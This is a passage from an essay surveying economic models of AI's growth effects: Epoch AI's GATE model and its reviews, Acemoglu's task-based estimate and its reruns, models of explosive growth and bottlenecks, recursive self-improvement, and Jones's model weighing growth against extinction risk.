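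Erdil and colleagues took the 5% from surveys of the rates that governments use to discount goods. In the formula r = ρ + ηg, those surveys give values for r, the discount rate on goods, but the model uses the 5% as ρ, the rate of impatience. With ordinary growth of 2.75% per person, the planner's discount rate on goods is about 9%, above the 3 to 7% that they say rich countries tend to use. The model does not permit a rate of impatience below 3%, so a reader who thinks that all generations count equally cannot enter that view.

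This value judgement hardly affects the policy conclusion. Raising the discount rate to 7% would reduce the present value of benefits that arrive in ten years by another 18%, which is far too little to explain why the planner invests about a hundred times as much as real companies. A more patient planner would presumably invest even more.

GATE starts with $450 trillion of ordinary capital in the world, 6.5% of which wears out every year. Replacing that takes about $29 trillion a year, roughly everything the world saves. To put $25 trillion into AI as well, people would have to cut their consumption by nearly a third or let buildings and machines decay. Epoch AI reports that much of the money comes out of ordinary capital. In the model, an average household bears this cost and gets the benefits a few years later. Leontief's scenarios required similar sacrifices from poor countries, but there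 it was at least clear who would make them.

The household also owns all the chips. Potlogea and Ho explain the huge investment partly by noting that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, much of which AI would capture. That gives an investor a good reason to buy chips, but a household that both earns the wages and owns the chips gains only from the extra output. Benzell considers the shift of income from workers to owners the largest in history. He expects it to affect growth too, because owners and workers save different shares of their income. When he met one of GATE's authors before the release, he suggested letting users set the saving rate, but in the released model the planner still chooses it.

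GATE has no regions, so it can't show whether the new output reaches the countries whose people went without. Countries enter the model only through its figure for world population growth. Erdil and colleagues weighted each group of countries by income per person, which gave about 0.5% a year, and then halved that because birth rates are falling. Weighting by income makes sense for forecasting the labour force, since a worker in a rich country produces more. But the planner uses the same figure to count the people whose wellbeing matters. Poor countries have the fastest-growing populations, so the count leaves out many of their future citizens. This barely affects the results, because it changes the planner's discounting by only a fraction of a percentage point.

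None of the three options relaxes any of these assumptions. They change what investors believe, how much investors gain from research and whether workers can move. When workers cannot move, output grows more slowly, but nobody in the model loses a livelihood, because everybody shares the average income.

### Growth without side effects

By default, land and natural resources play no part in production, though a user can give them a weight of up to 0.3. The program does limit the heat that chips give off to 1% of the energy that the Earth radiates each year, which would let chips use about 100 times as much energy as humanity uses today. In the model, heat reduces the usable computing power but harms nobody, and there are no carbon emissions.

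GATE also leaves out accidents, weapons and loss of control over AI systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentions loss of control in *On Not Feeling the AGI* (2025), but he is more concerned that the model omits regulatory, legal and social obstacles, which he argues would matter most in a world without a takeoff.

Adding harm to the model could reverse the advice on investment, which none of the frictions does. If faster AI development makes a disaster more likely, the best amount to invest may be lower than $25 trillion, and could even be lower than what companies spend now. That amount depends on uncertain facts, namely how likely a disaster is and how much extra speed adds to the danger, and on a value judgement about how much growth is worth a given risk. Leaving harm out sets it at zero, which hardly anybody in the debate would defend. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge in a parenthesis that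 their conclusion about underinvestment "needs to be weighed against the negative externalities from AI development".

### The reviews and the adjustable model

Epoch AI published comments from two outside reviewers. The economist Ben Golub called the model "an impressive achievement" and recommended publication, possibly in a leading journal. But he thought its treatment of people and AI was too rigid, because ρ never changes in GATE, whereas an AI system that assists experienced staff today might supervise or replace them later. He also wanted the model to allow for new kinds of work, and for taxes and subsidies on investment. He questioned whether the world does too little AI research, since companies ignore the risks they impose on others as well as the benefits, and noted that slowing down might be good for society.

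In *Comments from Ryan*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made the opposite criticism, that the model understates what AI could do. He objected to what he considered "fatal assumptions" that in effect leave out AI systems faster or better than people. Such systems might speed up research or the construction of chip factories. When he ran the website's 95th-percentile scenario, the result was much milder than what he thought most likely. He suspected that no settings could make the model match his view.

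Potlogea and Ho are reassured by receiving criticism from both directions and recommend moderate confidence in explosive growth. But both sides could be right, because Greenblatt's objection is about how quickly AI could improve itself and the economists' objections are about how quickly the economy could absorb it. Golub's point about risk is a separate one, about whether faster growth would be worth having.

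Epoch AI acknowledges other limits. GATE omits technical progress outside AI, including any that AI might bring about, which makes growth too slow. It also treats AI as a perfect substitute for people in physical work without counting the robots this would need, which makes growth too fast. Epoch AI warns that the model probably makes poor predictions near and after full automation. For example, the planner stops training new AI systems once they can do every human task, as if further training had no value. The highest growth rates occur around this point, so they are the least reliable.

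The website let people run tests of the model that were not reported in the paper. During one podcast, Benzell and Fradkin found that even pessimistic settings gave 10% growth, and a reader learns more about GATE from that than from any single run. Donella Meadows had advised sponsors to give their models to ideological enemies, and Epoch AI came closer to doing so than the teams of the 1970s did.

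As with the Mesarovic–Pestel model, however, the modellers decided what users could change and by how much. No setting adds a second household, a poor region or a disaster. Users also had to watch for errors in the program's search for the best plan, because a surprising result could be a discovery or a fault in the calculation. Epoch AI advised them to change a setting slightly and see whether the result jumped. The introduction to the current documentation no longer mentions the website.

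The two reviewers question parts of the model, but neither reports a run using his own assumptions, so readers cannot tell how much their objections would change the results. Golub thought taxes and subsidies would be easy to add and called the study of such distortions "the lowest-hanging fruit", but the documentation still lists only the original three options.

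## Acemoglu's small estimate and its reruns

A year before Epoch AI released GATE, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu circulated a far lower forecast, which he later published as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 0.7% in the United States over ten years. Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, usually rises faster than TFP, because businesses that become more productive also invest in more equipment. Forecasters use both measures, and confusing them can make forecasts seem to disagree when they don't.

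### Four numbers multiplied together

Acemoglu relied on a result called Hulten's theorem. If an activity makes up 2% of the economy and its cost falls by 10%, the economy can produce about 0.2% more with the same resources. For AI this gives

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

He took each part from published research. Language models and the software built on them could greatly speed up tasks that make up 19.9% of the economy. A study of computer vision found that businesses would profit from automating only 23% of the tasks that the technology could do. Acemoglu applied that figure to all AI, which left 4.6% of the economy. In two experiments, AI raised workers' productivity by 14% in customer service and 40% in professional writing, an average of 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of such tasks, so AI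 would cut their total cost by about 14.4%.

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or about 0.7%

Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high. The experiments covered tasks in which success is easy to recognise, and he expected smaller savings on tasks where success is harder to judge, such as diagnosing a persistent cough. Allowing for such tasks lowered the estimate to 0.53%, the figure that Ye and colleagues halved for the cautious version of their climate model.

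### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept Acemoglu's formula and reread the literature behind each input.

| | Tasks exposed to AI | Share of those worth automating | Labour saved | Labour's share of cost | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 54% | 0.7% |
| Aghion and Bunel, lowest inputs | 18.5% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.7% |
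| Aghion and Bunel, main estimate | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% |
| Aghion and Bunel, highest inputs | 68% | 80% | 40% | 57% | 12.4% |

Aghion and Bunel's main estimate is ten times Acemoglu's. Their exposure figure of 60% is three times his, and its source is the weakest of the four. It comes from a study of the abilities that each occupation draws on, and a job can count as exposed even if AI can do only part of it. Aghion and Bunel acknowledged that the study did not measure shares of GDP.

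They had better grounds for changing the second input. The 23% is the share of exposed tasks worth automating at the computing costs of the time, so using it for a decade assumes that those costs don't fall. If they fall by 22% a year, as one estimate of recent trends suggests, the share rises to about half within ten years. If they halve every year, it rises to 80%. Changing this input alone raises Acemoglu's result from 0.7% to 1.4% in the first case and 2.3% in the second. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster than 22% a year.

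Economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, also reran the formula, but replaced the share of tasks worth automating with an estimate of how fast firms would adopt AI in their core business. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth?*, put the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP a year, and a later version of the paper raised this to between 0.3 and 0.9.

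Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, modelled AI adoption at three speeds, based on how quickly electricity, computers and the internet, and mobile phones spread. Depending on the speed, between 30% and about 60% of American firms use AI in 2034. AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, but only 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan, where finance, software and professional services make up less of the economy. On these assumptions, AI widens the gaps between G7 members, which an average for the group would not show.

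No choice of inputs to Acemoglu's formula could have produced growth like GATE's. If AI could help with every task in the economy, using it were always profitable, and it saved 40% of the labour, the formula would give 1 × 1 × 0.40 × 0.57, or 23% over ten years, which is about 2% a year. GATE's default run reaches 23% growth in 2027 alone.

### Newer estimates and the record so far

AI companies have begun to supply inputs from their own data. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses a sample of 100,000 conversations with the company's model, Claude. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken people about 90 minutes on average without AI and that its help made them about 80% faster. Under the standard method, these estimates imply that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for a decade. TIME reported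 the equivalent TFP figure as 1.1 points, about sixteen times Acemoglu's.

Several things push this estimate up. It relies on the model's ratings of its own usefulness, people tend to bring the model tasks it is good at, and the conversations do not record the time people spend checking its work afterwards. According to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's report of January 2026, allowing for tasks at which Claude fails cut the figure to 1.2 points, or 1.0 for the harder mix of tasks that businesses send to Claude through their own software. Anthropic also assumed that AI models would not improve over the decade, which pushes the estimate down.

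Independent forecasts still differ. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, from a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects a total gain of 1.5% by 2035, according to Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026). In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) expect up to one percentage point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

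| Estimate for the United States | TFP, points a year | Labour productivity, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | about 0.1 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.07 to 1.24 | not stated |
| *Miracle or Myth?*, 2024 version | 0.25 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | not stated | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Bontadini and colleagues | not stated | up to 1.0 |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
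| Anthropic's revision, January 2026 | not stated | 1.0 to 1.2 |

Official statistics do not yet show which estimate is closest. American labour productivity grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is barely above the 2.0% average for 2017 to 2024. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports growth at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter alone, but quarterly figures vary a lot and the release did not explain the rise.

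Recent productivity growth looks stronger when compared with the slower years before the pandemic. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that labour productivity grew about 0.7 percentage points a year faster in the two and a half years after ChatGPT came out than in 2015 to 2019. If AI caused all of that, Acemoglu's estimate is about seven times too low. But the pandemic also reshuffled workers and firms, and nobody has convincingly separated that effect from AI's. In a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% in the year to early 2026, but more than 80% of the firms reported that AI had no effect on their productivity over the previous three years.

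Bontadini and colleagues argue that AI is already visible in American productivity figures, because software and software research account for half of the growth from 2017 to 2024. Their calculation is good evidence that software matters but much weaker evidence about AI, because it covers all software and most of the period came before ChatGPT.

The statistics could never confirm Acemoglu's forecast directly, because ordinary fluctuations are many times larger than a gain of 0.1 percentage points a year. But they could refute it, since an extra percentage point a year, sustained for several years while adoption spread, would be hard to miss.

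### What the formula leaves out

Acemoglu limited his model to existing tasks that AI makes cheaper. He left out new products, new kinds of work and any effect of AI on the pace of research. He looked only ten years ahead and based his assumptions about AI's abilities largely on studies of 2023 models.

In explaining these choices, he accepted that AI could change science, citing its success in predicting protein shapes, but thought large advances of this kind were unlikely within ten years. He regards new tasks as central to growth in wages and productivity, but does not think AI will create useful ones automatically. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he asks where such tasks for people would come from and answers, "I don't think we know those yet". He believes larger gains are possible if the industry concentrates on giving workers, such as electricians and teachers,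 reliable information they can use, but he doubts that it is doing so.

The choices still largely determine the answer, because a saving on 4.6% of the economy is bound to be small, whatever AI does to the other 95.4%. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, observe that the low forecasts consider only recent models, such as GPT-4 from 2023, and cite an estimate that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. At that pace, task length grew more than sixtyfold between early 2023 and late 2026, so a list of exposed tasks from 2023 was out of date well before the end of the ten-year forecast.

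Counting only a one-off saving also leaves out later improvement in the machines. The economists Jones and Tonetti find that the main gain from automation comes from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines that keep getting better. Across the sectors they studied, machines improved faster by 3 percentage points a year or more. If AI first makes a task 14% cheaper and its cost then falls by 3% a year, the task is 37% cheaper after ten years. Across Acemoglu's 4.6% of the economy, this raises the gain from 0.7% to 1.7%. That is still small, so over ten years the omission matters less than the short list of tasks does.

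Leaving out research may be the most important choice. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) calls AI's effect on innovation "a crucial open question". It compares AI with the light bulb, which raised output once and then stopped adding to growth, and with inventions such as the microscope, which helped people make further discoveries. Bontadini and colleagues model AI as the second kind of invention, which lowers the cost of producing software, designs and research. They expect its effect to come sooner than that of steam power because software already makes up about 4% of GDP in some economies, a share that steam engines took about a century to reach. Their estimate of one point a year is about ten times Acemoglu's figure for labour productivity, but far below explosive growth. Forecasts of explosive growth depend on AI replacing workers in much of the economy,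 as well as helping them.

The ten-year limit, like the early end date of Leontief's study for the United Nations, excludes effects that take longer. Aghion and Bunel note that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, because factories first had to replace the central shaft that drove all their machines. Acemoglu's formula, applied to the first ten years of electric power, would have correctly given a small number. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) treat the proper time frame for predictions as one of the points on which believers and sceptics disagree for non-technical reasons.

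According to MIT's Sloan business school, Acemoglu acknowledges that his estimate would be considerably higher if AI affected a larger share of tasks or made discoveries. Both possibilities are uncertain, and deciding how much evidence to require before including them in the estimate involves inductive risk.

The two kinds of change matter for different policies. Aghion and Bunel put France's potential productivity growth at 0.5% a year, and their main estimate of AI's effect would more than double that rate. A finance minister planning pensions therefore needs to know which inputs are right. The reruns are of little use to a minister deciding whether to prepare for mass automation, because they all keep a formula that cannot represent it.

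### Output that makes people worse off

Unlike most forecasts, Acemoglu's does not count every increase in output as a gain. He argues that AI will create some "bad" tasks, such as designing algorithms that manipulate people online. These tasks raise GDP because companies earn money from them, but they lower welfare. He estimates that they might add 2% to GDP while reducing welfare by 0.72%.

The second figure is based on a social media experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues. American college students wanted an average of about $53 to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed, but they would have paid about $19 on average for everyone, themselves included, to leave. Many used the apps mainly because others did. The ratio of $19 to $53 is 0.36, and 0.36 × 2% gives the loss of 0.72%.

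Acemoglu left this loss out of his headline estimate. Including it would cancel the whole 0.7% gain from automation, so people would be no better off even though GDP was noticeably higher.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Acemoglu gives no reason to expect AI's harms to resemble those of social media, or to expect harmful new tasks to outweigh useful ones. The objection is strong because he left out useful new tasks on the grounds that nobody knows what they will be, yet put a number on harmful ones using students' views of two apps. This difference in treatment determines whether his result is positive or negative. If some of the extra 2% came from new services worth what people paid for them, total welfare would fall only if the harmful tasks brought in more than about 74% of the money.

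That makes it important to decide which tasks are bad, but nobody has a good rule for doing so. The same AI system may write an advertisement that tells one customer about a cheaper medicine and another that talks someone into a loan he can't afford. Bursztyn's method lets users judge what is good for them, so the economist doesn't have to. The method works less well when the product changes what its users want. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create, in which case its users' choices are poor evidence of their welfare.

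Ruan also describes an error in the other direction. When the price of a digital service falls almost to zero, GDP misses most of the benefit to its users, even if that benefit is enormous. A free chatbot that explains a medical letter, for example, adds almost nothing to measured output. Subtracting bad tasks without adding such benefits would make AI look worse than it is.

Acemoglu is nevertheless more candid than economists who use GDP without comment, and so implicitly judge that everything people pay for is worth its price. The choice of measure also affects policy. A government that aims to raise output has no reason to restrain AI-driven advertising, while one that accepts Acemoglu's figures has grounds to tax or limit it, even if that slows growth somewhat.

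## Models of explosive growth and of bottlenecks

Acemoglu's formula adds up one-off savings, so it cannot show whether automation would speed up growth itself. Economists have built other models for that purpose, and their results differ far more than the forecasts do. In one run in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), American incomes grow by 2.5% a year in 2075, compared with about 2% now. A simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a singularity, a date at which the equations give infinite values, within six years. No economy could get there, so the result means that growth keeps speeding up until something outside the model stops it.

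Much of the difference between these models comes from two assumptions: how well a plentiful task can make up for a scarce one, and how strongly extra research improves technology as new ideas get harder to find. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to the first assumption.

### Substitution between tasks

Suppose an economy consists of two equally important tasks, each producing one unit, and AI makes one of them 100 times larger. Total output, Y, then follows from the formula that GATE uses to combine tasks:

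Y = (½ × X1^ρ + ½ × X2^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

X1 and X2 are the amounts of the two tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and Y = 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5/1) = 1.98. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function that the Bariloche team used, and Y is the square root of 100, or 10.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output when one task grows 100-fold | Output when it grows without limit |
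|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

Below 1, the task that has not grown puts a ceiling on output. A hospital that can read any number of scans for nothing still needs nurses at the bedside. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links". If machines can do some tasks in unlimited amounts, and those tasks make up a share s of the economy's costs, output rises to

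(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

times its old level. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also apply the formula to half of all paid work, roughly the part that somebody could do remotely at a computer. That half accounts for a third of GDP. Unlimited automation of it raises output by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, by half at 0.5 and more than threefold at 0.75.

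These figures assume that the people whose work AI takes over do no other work. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the labour available there would double, and the gain at 0.3 would be nearly 50%. That is still modest for such an extreme assumption about AI, but more than twice the published figure.

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity between tasks of 0.3 for their main results. They cite a review that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3 on average, and newer studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower, because these figures also reflect firms replacing workers by handing whole tasks to machines. They find further support in the history of computers. Computing power has become vastly more plentiful since 2000, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from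 about 4.3% to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

Earlier inventions support the same conclusion. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) notes that the major technologies of the last 150 years never changed America's long-run growth rate of about 2%, and suggests that the economy may have needed all of them just to keep that pace.

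This evidence makes an elasticity above 1 unlikely, at least for the kinds of automation seen so far. With an elasticity below 1, automation could still make an economy many times richer before output levels off. Suppose that machines eventually do 95% of tasks in unlimited amounts and can never do the other 5%. If all tasks have equal weight, output rises at most 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3 and 20-fold at 0.5.

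If machines can do every task, there is no ceiling at any elasticity. Estimates from past data cannot show whether that will happen, because people have always had plenty left to do. Jones and Tonetti expect some tasks to stay with people for decades, such as caring for a confused dementia patient at night or running a kindergarten class. Some of these may stay with people because we want a person there, even if a robot could do the work. The share of tasks left to people therefore depends partly on what people value and partly on engineering. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect that once AI can do all the thinking, the bottleneck will instead be the computers and robots it runs on.

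### Returns to research

To represent research, most of these models use some version of the equation that GATE uses for software:

growth of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−φ)

A is the level of technology and R is research effort. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another. If φ is 1, ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that the same number of researchers achieve.

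Human researchers can therefore keep progress steady only if their number keeps growing. If research effort grows at a rate n a year, technology eventually grows at n times the return to research, λ/φ.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that software twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. R is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

growth of A = constant × A^(λ − φ)

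If λ is larger than φ, the return to research is above 1 and each improvement speeds up the next one. The table gives an example in which φ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| Return to research | Time until software is 1,000 times as efficient | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 25 years | Progress keeps slowing down |
| 1 | 10 years | Progress continues at the same pace |
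| 1.25 | 5 years | Efficiency becomes infinite after 6.3 years |

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. This follows only if the return to research is above 1. With a return of 0.75, progress slows down even if AI does all the research.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the return to research can be estimated from past data. The return is above 1 if software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. The research group Forethought thinks this is probably the case. However, its *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* measures effort by the number of human researchers, and AI companies have also used far more computing power for experiments. Counting that computing power as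 research effort lowers the estimated return whenever computing power grows faster than staff.

### From shared equations to opposite conclusions

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones combined both assumptions in a model circulated in 2017. In the model, machines take over tasks in production and research at a pace the modellers set in advance. According to Jones and Tonetti, growth in the model can explode if AI does every task in both, but bottlenecks may hold growth back while some tasks still need people.

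According to Trammell and Korinek's survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2026), fully automating production would be enough to transform growth. Today an extra machine is of limited use without an extra worker. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, doubling the machines would double output, and the economy could grow as fast as people reinvested what it produced. Automating research would speed up this change but might not produce it alone.

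Jones and Tonetti make the pace of automation endogenous. In their model, new ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. Calibrating the model required the share of tasks that machines had taken over since 1950. No statistical office has recorded this, so they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each sector and estimate when machines took them over, which they call their "heroic measurement". Their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people depends on ChatGPT's answers. For American business as a whole, the gap is at least 3.6 percentage points a year, but this lower bound fell to 0.1 points when they halved the rate of automation as a test.

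One version of the model continues this history. Growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than without acceleration. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth is 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. American productivity is growing by about 2% a year, so the economy is not on that path so far.

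Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in one number, which is approximately

(0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Above 1, growth explodes, provided that the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero. In the historical version x is 1.7% and the number is just under 1. In the computer version x is 4% and the number is about 2.

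Raising only the elasticity in this formula, from 0.3 to 0.5, takes the historical version from just under 1 to 1.3, which implies explosive growth. But Jones and Tonetti's rough formula for the date puts that explosion about 170 years away. For a government planning for 2060, the change in elasticity would matter less than a faster pace of automation.

The pace of automation also helps to explain the six-year result. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the research tasks in other fields. Progress in one field raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough. So both teams accept that weak links exist but differ over how soon machines will remove them.

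Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a separate probability for each feedback loop. It puts the chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%, compared with about 65% for better chip technology alone and about 80% for producing more chips. These probabilities are the researchers' judgements.

### Whether AI research already feeds on itself

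Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look for the feedback in AI companies' own research. Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build better AI. They ask whether progress would speed up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. It would if

return to research × rise in research effort per point of AI capability × points gained from better software > 1

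They measure capability with an index from Epoch AI, which rises by about 6.5 points each time software becomes 2.7 times as efficient. They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Each extra point on the index therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15%, since 1/6.5 is 0.15.

Cunningham and colleagues have "almost no evidence" on the actual rise per point. Their rough estimate of 9% comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive, and from a gain of 16 points on the index over roughly the same period (1.09^16 ≈ 4). They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

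That conclusion depends on how fast software has been improving, and the studies they list give different rates. The table keeps their other figures and assumes that research effort triples every year.

| Estimated yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Rise in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
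| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With a tenfold gain, 9% per point would be enough, and AI research would already be accelerating itself. But the engineers probably overstated their gains, and technical workers in another survey reported being only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. A twofold gain over 16 points is about 4% per point, which is too low in every row. The evidence therefore leans towards Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion but does not settle the question.

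The feedback is probably changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic tested how often its AI models chose a better next step in a research project than human researchers did. Its 2025 models did so half the time, and a model tested in April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

Substitution also matters within research. AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and if thinking cannot replace experiments, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for it. One study tried to estimate how far thinking can replace experiments from changes in the relative price of labour and computing, but the results were inconclusive. Better software may also need larger training runs before it is useful, in which case progress would stall if companies stopped buying chips.

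AI could also speed up only part of the work. If running a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls by only half. This is the two-task example at an elasticity of 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They think an acceleration is more likely in work that is easy to check, such as writing code or proving theorems, than in the abilities the wider economy needs. AI could then improve explosively at designing algorithms while GDP grew at its usual rate.

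### Defaults, horizons and the worse mistake

The elasticity of substitution and the return to research are both uncertain facts, but modellers have to choose a figure for each before better data arrive, and their choice shapes what most readers take away. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity at 0.3, the low end of the estimates they cite for capital and labour, because they treat those estimates as upper bounds. GATE's default is about 0.6, and it lets AI eventually do every task. Both defaults are defensible, but readers who see only one model will get very different impressions of how much the evidence has settled, depending on which one they see.

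The World3 team made a similar choice when it assumed that technology could not keep replacing natural resources. World3 collapses because its scarce input runs out. In the bottleneck models, the scarce input is the people who do the last human tasks, and they do not run out, so growth only slows.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents modest, substantial and extreme scenarios up to 2030 instead of a single default, which makes it harder to mistake an assumption for a forecast. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. However, the path of AI's abilities is an input to the model, so the model cannot show whether AI would speed up its own progress.

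A short time horizon can also hide a disagreement. Jones and Tonetti ran their historical version with three endings. In one, machines eventually do everything and growth explodes. In another, machines can never do 3% of tasks, and growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year. In the third, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three runs are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so the difference between them matters to somebody who gives equal weight to people living in 2200, but not to somebody who cares only about the next two generations.

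The models also use similar measures of the outcome. Ruan observes that economists who study AI generally judge it by output, income or something similar. By such measures, a parent's unpaid care for a child is not a weak link, although a shortage of it would make many people worse off.

Acting on any of these models involves inductive risk. If a government prepares for explosive growth that never comes, it may waste money and hold back useful technology. If it expects bottlenecks to limit growth and they give way within six years, it will have little time to write laws or retrain workers. Someone who thinks the second mistake is much worse could reasonably prepare even if explosive growth is unlikely.

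Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that bottlenecks, or weak links, delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward. Growth comes only once machines can do nearly all tasks, whereas an attacker using AI against the financial system has to break only one link. A low elasticity of substitution between tasks is therefore a reason to expect slower growth, but not a reason to postpone safeguards.

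The policy test gives different results for different decisions. Public budgets for 2045 depend on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks, because the historical and computer versions of Jones and Tonetti's model differ enormously by then. GDP would be a poor early warning of an explosion, because it could grow normally while AI research accelerated. Cunningham and colleagues recommend tracking the research itself. They ask AI companies to publish how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI labour, and how much each new model speeds up their work.

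## Models that weigh growth against extinction

GATE's planner puts a quarter of the world's output into AI partly because the model includes no risks from AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones asked how such advice changes if the AI might also kill everyone. In his simplest model, each year that society runs an advanced AI adds 10% to consumption per person and brings a small chance of human extinction. Society chooses how many years to run it.

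### Forty years or four

Jones gives death a value of zero. Suppose that a year of life brings wellbeing of v + ln c, where c is consumption per person relative to today's and v is the value of a year at today's consumption. After T years of growth at a rate g, wellbeing is v + gT. If the chance of extinction is δ a year, humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). Society therefore chooses T to maximize

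e^(−δT) × (v + gT)

and the best choice is

T = 1/δ − v/g

or zero if that is negative.

Jones set v at 6. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which for a 40-year-old with 40 years left comes to $250,000 a year, about six times what the average American consumes in a year. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, the formula gives 100 − 60 = 40 years of running the AI. Each additional year adds 0.1 to wellbeing and carries a 1% chance of losing all of it, so running the AI is worthwhile until wellbeing reaches 10. By then people are about 55 times as rich, and the chance that humanity has died out is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

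This alarming answer comes from the logarithm, which implies that doubling a person's consumption adds the same wellbeing however rich the person already is. Jones also tried formulas in which wellbeing levels off as consumption grows. They use a curvature parameter, which DICE calls η and he calls γ, and a constant that keeps the value of life today at 6.

| Curvature γ | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
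|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithm) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With a curvature of 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. Wellbeing is therefore 6 today, and it can't rise above 7 however much consumption grows. After a few years of fast growth, society has about as much to lose from extinction as before but much less to gain from further growth, so it stops taking the risk.

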